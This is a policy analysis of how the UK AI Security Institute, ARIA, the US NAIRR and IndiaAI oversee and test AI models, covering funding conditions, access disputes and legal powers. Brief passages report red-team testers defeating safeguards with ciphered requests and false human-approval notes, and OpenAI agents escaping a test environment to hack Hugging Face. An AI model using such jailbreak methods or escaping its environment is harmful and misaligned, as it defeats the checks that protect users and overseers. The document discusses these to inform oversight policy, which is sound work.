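### NAIRR

NAIRR's terms are layered because NSF's agreement is with the University of California, not with the researchers who use the computing. NSF can withhold money from the university or suspend its award, but neither step directly penalises a researcher in another state who misuses a donated processor. Researchers receive computing rather than cash, so they have no money to repay. The practical penalty is losing access, now and in future rounds.

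The operations centre must set "appropriate security requirements" for users, partners and resources, and build safeguards and access controls into the new portal. The solicitation leaves the content of those requirements to the centre and does not require researchers to test the models they build. "Interpretability, security, and trust" is one of NAIRR's four goals, but NSF's suggested measures of success are counts of things such as users, patents, start-ups and conference papers. The centre may add its own measures.

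Three upcoming deadlines are useful to an overseer who wants safety conditions. The centre's detailed plan for its first two years is due three months after the award, around December 2026. A revised plan for measuring success is due around March 2027, and a plan for allocating computing around September 2027. The allocation plan is the natural place for conditions on users, and NSF can ask for them before it approves any change to the pilot services.

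In January 2023 the task force that Congress had set up to design NAIRR proposed an ethics advisory board and criteria for reviewing how proposed research and resources would affect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It also proposed a secure zone for sensitive data, with checks on the project, the people, the setting, the data and the results. The pilot adopted the secure zone, which the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead. The solicitation for the operations centre mentions a possible advisory board for the whole programme, but does not make the centre responsible for setting up an ethics board.

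The secure tier and the proposed ethics review deal mainly with harm to the people whose data researchers use. They would do less about a model that helps someone attack a computer network. A team that trained a model on public code, with no personal data, would have no reason to use the secure tier, however good the model became at finding security flaws.

Acceptable-use rules fill part of this gap, because researchers have to follow the policies of whoever supplies the resource. A team with credits for a commercial model must follow that company's rules, such as a ban on developing weapons. But these rules are written to protect the supplier, and they can deter researchers from probing a model for flaws, work that NAIRR exists partly to support. NSF could ask donors to exempt approved safety research.

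### What one award could buy

The 4,096 processors that Sarvam had for six months were Nvidia H100s from Yotta, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. The lowest bid for a six-month reservation of this type of chip was 139 rupees an hour.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per processor | 180 days × 24 | 4,320 |
| Total GPU hours | 4,096 × 4,320 | 17,694,720 |
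| Full bill | 17,694,720 × 139 rupees | 245.96 crore rupees |
| Public subsidy at 40% | 245.96 × 0.4 | 98.4 crore rupees |

The published figures are a bill of 246.71 crore and a subsidy of 98.68 crore (about 11.5 million US dollars), so the estimate is within 0.3%. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Sarvam's award alone was nearly twice that, so the official total probably leaves out the model builders.

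The public contribution may be larger than 98.68 crore rupees. An unnamed source in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* said model builders get all their computing free and the 40% rate applies to other work. The debentures might explain the difference, if the government paid 40% as a subsidy and took a stake in return for the rest. A 1–2% stake in a company worth $1.5 billion would be worth about 140 to 280 crore, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

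Taking the lower figure, suppose IndiaAI had set aside 2% of the subsidy for testing, or 19.7 million rupees (about $230,000). With assumed rates for the staff, it could have bought:

| Item | Cost (million rupees) |
|---|---|
| Four testers for six months, at 5 million rupees a year each | 10.0 |
| 64 H100 processors for a month, at 149 rupees an hour | 6.9 |
| Native speakers to check answers in 22 Indian languages, at 100,000 rupees per language | 2.2 |
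| Total | 19.1 |

This would pay for a decent check of whether the model gives dangerous medical advice, whether it leaks personal data, and whether its safeguards fail when a user switches from English to Tamil. The kind of work AISI does on cyber attacks and biological weapons needs rarer experts and security clearance, so this would not cover it. For a model well behind the most capable ones, the cheaper tests are probably more useful.

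The same 2% of all the subsidies in the register would come to 26.5 crore rupees, more than the mission's whole "Safe and Trusted AI" allocation of 20.46 crore.

Enforcing the duty would take some care, because the government pays its share of the computing bill to the supplier, and computing time cannot be taken back once Sarvam has used it. IndiaAI may also have paid the whole subsidy before there is a finished model to test. It could hold back 10% of the subsidy, or ₹9.9 crore, from the final month's payment. Sarvam would pay that amount to Yotta itself and get it back when the tester delivered the report. This is five times the cost of the tests, so skipping them would cost Sarvam more than doing them. Repayment should depend on completing the tests and fixing serious problems, because requiring a good score would encourage Sarvam to choose a lenient tester.

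### Would recipients go elsewhere?

Safety conditions could drive recipients to private suppliers, and the government would then lose its influence over the model without making it any safer. Besides the cost, a start-up might worry that tests could delay a release or that a bad result could frighten investors.

If Sarvam had left the subsidy scheme in 2025, the same computing hours would have cost it at least 98 crore rupees more, even at IndiaAI's negotiated rate. At the market price that the ministry listed for comparison, 400.50 rupees an hour, they would have cost about 560 crore more. The lower figure is safer because list prices tend to exaggerate what big customers pay. Even if testing delayed the release by two months and each month cost the company 10 crore, the total cost of testing would be about 22 crore, less than a quarter of the subsidy.

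The objection is much stronger for small recipients. A test costing 19.7 million rupees would be more than 80 times the largest subsidy that IndiaAI approves automatically. Small recipients would not accept that cost, and most small projects don't need the test. The testing duty should therefore scale with the size of the award. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites a count by the news site ThePrint of 304 computing approvals up to October 2026. Sixteen of them, to companies building foundation models, accounted for 83% of the subsidy. A testing duty on those 16 would cover most of the money and leave the other 288 recipients with only the screening question.

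Scaling the safety conditions does not help once a company has other sources of money. In June 2026 Sarvam raised 2,210 crore rupees from private investors, according to VCCircle's *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech* (2026). Just 11% of that would have covered its entire 2025 computing bill. If IndiaAI offered it more processors with strict conditions, Sarvam could refuse, and the companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to do so. A refusal would save public money, but the untested model would still reach the public, and only a law could prevent that.

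NAIRR's academic users have fewer alternatives, so conditions on their computing are more likely to hold. The same is true of many universities that ARIA funds. The best time to set conditions for start-ups is before the award, when they need the processors and have not yet found other investors. The government was in a much stronger position to ask Sarvam for a safety test in April 2025 than it is today.

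## Testing companies' models without a legal right to them

AISI has about as much hold over the big AI companies as the Indian government now has over Sarvam. AISI has no money or computing power that the companies need, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its access to the companies' models depends on goodwill, which only legislation could replace. In September 2026 AISI lost early access to some of the newest American models, largely because of decisions in Washington.

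The other three programmes have less need for companies' unreleased models. IndiaAI comes closest to having a legal right, because the government gets a licence to use the models it pays for. ARIA and NAIRR's researchers use commercial models on terms the companies accept.

### What the companies give AISI

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments and leading AI companies agreed in principle that governments should help test powerful models before and after release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of AISI, gave two main reasons for government testing. Developers tested their own models, but to no common standard of quality, and some national security tests needed secret knowledge, so only governments could run them. The government promised "publicly accountable evaluations" in the document, but AISI was not a regulator and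 still isn't.

Ordinary paid access to a model isn't enough for this work. A public version refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who asks it for help with a cyber attack mostly learns how good its safeguards are. To find out what the model itself can do, AISI needs a version with those safeguards weakened or removed. Knowing how the safeguards work also helps. Only the developer can supply these things, before or after release.

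Some developers have cooperated willingly. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that in autumn 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic gave the testers several versions of its systems, from unprotected to fully protected. The testers got past the safeguards, for example by writing requests in cipher and inserting false notes that a human had already approved the conversation, and Anthropic changed its safeguards in response. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed some of them. Google DeepMind has signed a separate research memorandum, which AISI's website describes as an expansion of their work together.

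The developer normally gets the results first so that it can fix problems. Ministers and security agencies can also see them, since AISI is part of government. The public usually gets pooled figures, although AISI and the American institute published joint reports on two named models in late 2024. Other evaluators face limits too. On 30 November 2026, Liam Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of one evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

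If AISI found, four days before a release, that a model could break into a hospital's network without help, it could tell the developer, warn the National Cyber Security Centre so that hospitals could prepare, and brief ministers. A minister could telephone the company's chief executive or criticise the company in public. But AISI, the Centre and ministers could not stop the release, which might happen on a server in California. When Narayan, the AI minister, told the companies in October 2026, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", he was making a request, because he had no power to order it.

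### The access dispute of autumn 2026

The dispute followed a summer in which the US government began deciding who could use the newest American models. In June it imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the Department of Commerce worried that users could get around their safeguards. The restrictions shut out foreign users for a time. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

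On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, models of the kind that AISI exists to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that they are one model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos refuses less in biology and cyber security and is only for vetted users. Anthropic rated the pair above all its earlier releases at cyber tasks. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low".

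AISI didn't get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Financial Times reported this a week later, and Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) notes that it was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had announced that access was limited for the moment to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen it. METR, an outside tester that is an American non-profit and not a government body, did check how far the model could speed up AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's view that this risk was low. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports fears of growing "protectionism" among American developers.

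OpenAI was still cooperating. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the first week of September, as the Cabinet Office pointed out when journalists asked about Anthropic. On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the withheld model at Prime Minister's Questions. In the reply that the Press Association reported, Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also make people safer (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*), but he gave no plan for getting the model.

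On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. According to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026), the official reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

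That account does not fit easily with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier. The US government may have finished its own review of Astra by then, or officials may have been applying the policy less consistently than they claimed. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg on 25 September. Kelly (2026) called it AISI's second blow of the month in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

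On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, so American developers could give AISI early access without going against the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' account, described a softer attitude to international safety work. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He didn't explain what that work had involved.

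Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The request must have come before the first report. By 11 October, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days.

### What AISI lost

A short delay does little harm to AISI's general understanding of what AI can do, because AISI could catch up quickly. AISI has measured that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every five months, which means it grows by about 8% in 17 days and about 20% in 40 days.

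Tests meant to influence a release, however, have to happen before it. If AISI had not seen Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol before 22 September, nothing that happened on 11 October could let it report a weakness before the public started using them. Late testing can still lead to a fix, but the developer then has to fix a product that customers already depend on, and anyone who found the weakness first has had time to use it.

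The episode also showed that AISI needs permission from both the developer and the government of the country where the developer is based. Anthropic and OpenAI may have been willing to share their models in late September. The White House, like AISI, was formally only making a request. But it had imposed export restrictions on Anthropic in June and could do so again, so a company had good reason to comply. AISI can't make a comparable threat, and a company that refuses its request loses little except some public credit.

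AISI can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download and run them. It found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So if the American companies cut AISI off completely, it could still learn roughly what their models could do, several months late. That would help in planning national defences but not in deciding whether a particular model should go on sale.

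Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should prepare for less access to companies' models. They want it to help British testing firms grow, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and lead research on checking developers' claims. These are sensible ways to stay useful, but they wouldn't replace tests of unreleased models and would compete with those tests for staff.

### The argument over legal powers

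Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. When an MP asked about regulatory powers for the AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2025, the junior minister Feryal Clark replied that the government was clear in its ambition to legislate on those models, according to Parallel Parliament. Asked in July whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, Clark cited the policy of regulating most AI at the point of use and mentioned neither AISI nor any bill (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd gave the Lords a similar answer in October 2025 when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions, according to Parallel Parliament.

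Regulating at the point of use means that, for example, the medicines regulator checks an AI tool that reads X-rays, but nobody regulates the general-purpose model underneath. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, traces the policy to a "pro-innovation" strategy that had taken shape by 2022. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says the policy has merit but points out that many regulators lack the resources, powers and technical knowledge to carry it out. The policy also fits badly with what AISI looks for, such as a model's ability to plan a cyber attack. That ability exists before anyone has used the model, so no sector regulator has a reason to check for it.

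The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the new session, contained no AI bill. When Narayan told MPs on 20 May what the government was doing instead, he named AISI, regulation at the point of use and a growing industry of private testers, according to Westminster Brief.

In July several OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. Dame Chi Onwurah's letter of 4 September, best known for its questions about ARIA's chair, also asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough and whether he was considering new laws. Four days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and has separately proposed a regulator to license developers of models above certain levels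 of computing power and ability. Few private members' bills become law without the government's help, and a ban on development in Britain wouldn't give AISI access to models built in San Francisco.

#### The October measures

On 12 October Narayan said "we will legislate wherever necessary", but the measures he announced that day were more modest. The government would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to cover AI systems that escape human control. The bill sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals and energy companies, and extends them to data centres. The government would also consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. None of the measures announced in October would give AISI a right to test a model.

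Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) makes a better argument for legal powers than he may have intended. It compares the present with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament's first laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which started with four inspectors. Narayan concludes that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. That is true, but the Factory Act of 1833 also let the inspectors enter a mill whenever it was working, by day or night. AISI has experts but no equivalent right of access to companies' models.

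#### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors sent Burnham their four-page letter at the end of November, and the next day he read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. In one, the directors reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involved. In the other, they warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but again stressed their uncertainty.

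Neither passage contains a request for legal powers, and officials would not normally make one in a letter they expected the public to read. But if the directors are right, the voluntary arrangement has a new weakness. A company may use its best model internally to build the next one and not release it for months, or ever. Testing before release would miss this. Testers would need access to models in internal use, which is more than AISI's published memorandums clearly promise.

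Burnham answered with four principles for an international agreement, including a right for independent experts to check how developers manage risks. He suggested the experts might work inside the companies. He also said some people in the industry had told him governments needed to intervene.

### Would compulsion cost AISI trust and speed?

Opponents of legal powers can point to how much the companies have given AISI voluntarily. An engineer who wants AISI's help will explain an odd result over the telephone, or send a rough prototype that no statute would have covered. If the law listed what a company must provide, its lawyers might limit AISI to those items. Companies would also admit fewer problems to testers whose findings could lead to a fine.

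The speed of model releases is also a serious problem. In September Anthropic released new models 21 days apart, and OpenAI 19 days apart. If a legal notice gave a company two weeks to reply and the company then appealed to a tribunal, the model could easily be superseded before the process ended. The UK is also a fairly small market, so a developer that disliked the law could launch there last.

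These drawbacks depend a lot on how the law is written. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, so like AISI it is not a separate legal person. Its inspectors have legal powers to examine wreckage, take records and question witnesses, but their job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and the law restricts the use of what people tell them. Airlines and pilots routinely cooperate with them. Air crashes differ from unreleased software because nobody can deny that a crash has happened. Still, the example suggests that a body can hold legal powers in reserve without ruining its working relationship with the companies it examines.

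A law could keep the voluntary agreements and let AISI issue a notice only when a company refused access or ignored a serious finding. The notice could set a deadline of a few days and stay in force during an appeal. Because AISI is not a legal person, the law would give the power to a secretary of state and AISI's staff would use it on the minister's behalf, so Parliament would not have to create a new body.

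Such a law would still have had trouble with Mythos 5.1. The obvious way to make it apply to an American company is to require testing as a condition of offering a model in the UK, and Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. Fable 5.1 was for general use, so the law could have required testing of the same underlying model through that product. But a British Act could overcome a company's reluctance much more easily than an American president's. If the White House had objected, Anthropic would have had to disobey one government or the other, and it might have withdrawn Fable from Britain instead. British customers would then have lost the model, and AISI still wouldn't have got its test.

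### Brussels and Washington

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers over developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission exercises through its AI Office. The Commission set up the office in 2024 inside one of its own departments, so the office is formally no further from its political leaders than AISI is. The office can demand documents. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious EU-wide risk, it can test the model itself and require access to it, including the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines for refusing can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

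The AI Office's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of them yet. The office must have grounds for an evaluation, consult a board of member states and give reasons in its request, so the powers don't provide for routine checks before release. When a company cooperates, AISI can get an unreleased model earlier and with less paperwork, but if the company refuses, AISI has to wait for it to change its mind, while the AI Office can use its legal powers.

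In the United States, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress or in draft in early December, none of which is law. All would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval first. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, which is close to what Burnham suggested, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

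An American regulator could help Britain by sharing its results with AISI, as the two countries' institutes have done before. It could also hurt Britain by making permanent the arrangement that the White House asked for in September, in which American officials test first and the British wait until they have finished.

| Body | Distance from political leaders | Legal power to obtain a model | Legal power to stop a release |
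|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | None; part of the Cabinet Office | None | None |
| EU AI Office | None; part of the Commission | Yes, with grounds and reasons | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Proposed US regulator | Little; part of the Commerce Department | Varies between the bills | Yes, for dangerous models |
| ARIA | Considerable, under its own Act | Only what a funding agreement provides | Only what a funding agreement provides |

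Going by the table, the power to test comes from statute. The AI Office has this power even though it is not independent of its political leaders, while ARIA is largely independent but lacks the power. Independence might even have hurt AISI in the autumn, because ministers had to work with the US government before the tests could go ahead.

Distance from ministers matters more once a legal power exists, because somebody has to be willing to use it. A minister who might hold back an awkward test result could also leave a notice unsigned, especially during trade talks with Washington. Parliament could address this without moving AISI by letting its director decide whether to issue a notice and allowing the minister to overrule that decision only in a written statement to both Houses.

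## Keeping a safety mandate through reorganisations and competing aims

A legal right to test models would be of little use if a minister could close the testing body simply by announcing it. Ministers can also keep a body open but rename it, move it to another department or narrow its remit, and its safety work can shrink each time. How easily they can make any of these changes depends mostly on how the body was created.

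| | New name | New home | Narrower work | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | A minister's announcement | The prime minister's announcement | A minister's instruction | A minister's decision |
| ARIA | An Act of Parliament | The prime minister's announcement, for its sponsor department | ARIA's own decision, or a smaller grant from the minister | An Act until February 2032; after that, regulations that both Houses approve |
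| NAIRR Operations Center | Agreement between NSF and the university | An award to a different operator | A change in NSF's priorities or the agreed milestones | NSF stops paying, or the award runs out in 2031 |
| IndiaAI | Probably the ministry's decision | Probably a Cabinet decision, because the Cabinet gave it the work | A smaller annual budget | A Cabinet decision, or the end of its term in 2029 |

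### AISI's new name

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He explained the change to Parliament ten days later. In a letter to Dame Chi Onwurah's committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he said other DSIT programmes were handling. He had also instructed it to take a leading role in testing models from any country and had created a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse, and none of these changes needed a vote in Parliament.

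Kyle said in a written statement to both Houses that day that the team had "always focussed on" these priorities. The institute's founding document doesn't quite support this. In November 2023 the government had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms the institute would look for, so the remit did narrow on paper. Less changed in practice, because most of the institute's published tests had been about dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Kyle also kept in the mandate the risk that AI systems might become dangerous without people directing them, and that part has lasted. AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 and its directors' November letter to the prime minister were both about this risk.

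Some critics worried more about the institute's new partners than about its name. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to its partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. She welcomed signs that AISI might investigate the risks of military AI, but warned that superficial checks in the name of security could clear systems for defence use before they were ready. She wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships", whereas Kyle's statement described partnerships with the companies as a strength.

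AISI can't fully meet her demand while companies are free to refuse it access. Her fear of superficial checks is harder to assess. AISI reports that it has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, which suggests that those checks were not superficial, but much of its defence work is probably secret.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An overseer will learn more about what a body does than its name reveals by comparing its written remit, budget, number of technical staff and subjects of published work in the year before a change and the year after. The Treasury announced an extra £120 million for AISI in October 2026, after its renaming.

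### AISI's new department

When Andy Burnham broke up DSIT in July 2026, he moved AISI to the Cabinet Office together with AI strategy and the job of spreading AI across the public sector, according to *Machinery of Government changes*. The same fact sheet announced a new agency to run pensions, security vetting and the Government Car Service "at arm's length", which gave those services more distance from ministers than AISI.

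Two days later the government launched an AI Taskforce alongside AISI. The government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, gives the taskforce's remit as transforming public services and unlocking growth, and mentions AISI in one sentence. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the taskforce and attends Cabinet. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. Markson's (2026) *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* reports that he had left his post as science minister that same week.

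Ministers compare the Taskforce to the Vaccines Taskforce of 2020, which Vallance helped to start. The Vaccines Taskforce, in the business department, bought vaccines and helped companies make them, while a medicines regulator under the health department judged whether the vaccines were safe. That separation seems to be missing for AI, where the minister who leads the Taskforce also speaks for AISI in Parliament, and AISI isn't a regulator.

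The move may have changed less than it seems. DSIT also promoted AI while it housed the institute, and Kyle opened his 2025 statement on the renaming with the government's plan for AI growth. In the Cabinet Office, AISI has at least gained the attention of the prime minister, who read parts of its letter aloud to MPs. But a body so close to the prime minister can lose his favour as quickly as it gained it, and his successor could move it again.

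#### Jade Leung's two roles

In September 2026 Jade Leung stepped down for personal reasons from her full-time jobs as the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office announced that she would become AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

Leung had combined safety with promotion before. When Narayan thanked her, he credited her with building AISI and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. Her joint role should help the Taskforce hear early about flaws that AISI finds. But the role could become awkward if, for example, the Taskforce wanted to put an AI agent into benefit offices and AISI found that it leaked claimants' data. As security adviser, Leung should warn the Taskforce privately. As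 vice-chair of AISI, she might also have a say in what it published about a product her Taskforce colleagues were promoting. The Cabinet Office did not explain in its announcement how she should handle such a conflict.

### ARIA's protection and its change of course

The secretary of state can dissolve ARIA by regulations under section 8 of the UK's ARIA Act 2022, but not within ten years of the Act passing. The Act received royal assent on 24 February 2022, according to the UK government's explanatory notes (2022), so the earliest date is in February 2032, at least two and a half years after the next general election. The minister would then have to consult ARIA and win a vote in both Houses, and could transfer ARIA's property and contracts to another body. Times Higher Education's *Ministers give 'high-risk' science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021) reported, when ministers introduced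 the bill, that they wanted to give ARIA long-term security because ambitious research takes patience.

The protection has gaps. A government with a majority could ask Parliament to repeal the Act at any time, though it would have to defend the bill in public. A minister could also cut ARIA's money, because section 4 allows grants to ARIA but doesn't require them. When ARIA published its accounts in July 2026, the government had approved its grant only for 2026–27. A sudden cut would be much harder than a gradual one, because universities and companies are counting on £514.1 million from live agreements with ARIA, more than three times what it spent in 2025–26.

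The Act also protects the organisation but not its work on any particular subject. ARIA's legal functions are to do and support scientific research, and they don't specify AI, so ARIA could end all its work on AI safety without breaking the Act.

#### What happened to Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme shows how quickly a protected body can change direction. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another AI's proposed actions, for example in an electricity grid, and give mathematical guarantees of safety. One part developed the mathematical tools, another the machine learning, and another tested the results in real industries.

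ARIA (2025) planned to award the machine learning work to one organisation through an £18 million grant, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. It had already funded a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Close to the deadline, David Dalrymple, the programme director, told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. Companies' AI models had improved so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, when they called him. Dalrymple gives this account in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

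ARIA then dropped a planned second round of trials in real industries. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because it had rejected the idea the programme was testing, that developers might not openly release the most dangerous models. If developers had held those models back, a carefully guarded AI service would have been a safer alternative to a general chatbot, but open models became more capable than ARIA had projected. Nora Ammann took over as programme director, and ARIA published a revised plan in May 2026. The programme now aims to help AI agents write software together with a proof that the software is correct, starting with cyber security.

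There is a good case for the change. Parliament gave ARIA its freedom so that it could make decisions like this one. ARIA published its reasons, kept the £59 million budget, and avoided spending £18 million on something it no longer expected to be useful.

But the change also moved public money from trying to control what a powerful AI system does to mostly protecting computer systems from attackers. Both kinds of work reduce risk, but the new programme does less for someone worried mainly about uncontrolled AI. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to use the programme's free tools to train their next models. He sees this as good for both sides, since models that are better at proofs would make the tools more useful. A sceptic could reply that public safety money would then help companies build more capable AI.

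Nobody outside ARIA had to approve the change, and Parliament would find it hard to spot in the accounts. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the programme under the research area "Trust Everything, Everywhere". It was previously under "Mathematics for Safe AI". A committee that compares spending on safe AI from year to year should track the programme rather than the research area, because the move may look like a spending cut. The committee could also ask ARIA to write to it whenever a programme's aims change this much.

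### NAIRR, from pilot to award

The NAIRR pilot opened in January 2024 and was due to last two years, according to Axios (2024). President Biden had ordered it in an executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still operating. Because NSF was relying on its general powers to support research and computing, it could continue the pilot but was not required to.

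The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then recommended a permanent operations capability, and in September NSF opened the competition to run one. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), but final bids were not due until 4 February. NSF's choice of the San Diego Supercomputer Center became public on 1 September, so the pilot ran about seven months past its planned end without a permanent operator.

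The pilot's popularity probably helped it survive. By the time of the award it had connected about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, according to Bruch, so every senator had constituents who would notice if it closed. A safety institute rarely has users like that, and the people it protects don't know which accidents it prevented.

The award could keep NAIRR running until 2031 without guaranteeing that its safety work continues. NSF set NAIRR's goals, including the one on AI security and trust, and can change them during the award. The centre's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, already describes its work as aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. That doesn't conflict with safety research, but it suggests that scientific discovery is likely to get more attention. The centre's 24-month review is due around September 2028,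 a few months before a new president takes office.

#### The bills in Congress

The CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law. The House science committee approved a version in September 2024, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Its successor, H.R. 2385, has 26 Democratic and nine Republican sponsors, and the committee sent it to the full House by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). The bill's record showed no further action by early September. A Senate version dates from April 2026, according to AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

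A law would stop NSF from quietly ending NAIRR, but the programme would still depend on Congress for money each year. At the same meeting, the House Science Committee also approved a bill on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart. Members added a duty to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research without people, but withdrew amendments that would have raised the center's authorised funding to $100 million and let it hire enough technical experts. If the bill became law in that form, the center would have a firmer safety mandate without the extra money to carry it out.

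### IndiaAI's five years

India's Cabinet approved IndiaAI in March 2024 for five years, so the mission should run until early 2029. In January 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the first phase would end in five or six months and a second mission with more money would follow (Athrady, *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*). The first mission was still going in August, when the government reported choosing 20 Indian foundation models to support (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*). The two missions may overlap, or the timetable may have slipped.

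The mission has also shrunk through its budget, without a new Cabinet decision. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the mission spent only 19.24 crore rupees in 2024–25, about a ninth of that year's revised estimate. Even if it spends everything planned for the next two years, it will have used less than a fifth of its original outlay by March 2027. If the second mission replaced the first now, most of the money the Cabinet approved for the first would never be spent.

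*IndiaAI Mission 2.0*, a summary of plans for the second mission by the exam-preparation company Vajiram & Ravi, lists AI tools for small businesses, Indian models, chip design, more computing and fair pay for people whose work trains AI. It doesn't list safety testing, though a short summary could easily leave that out. India's AI Safety Institute, which Vaishnaw announced in January 2025, appears to have no legal basis outside the first mission. If the Cabinet wants to keep the institute, the safest course is to name it in the next approval and give it its own budget line.

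### Promotion and safety under one roof

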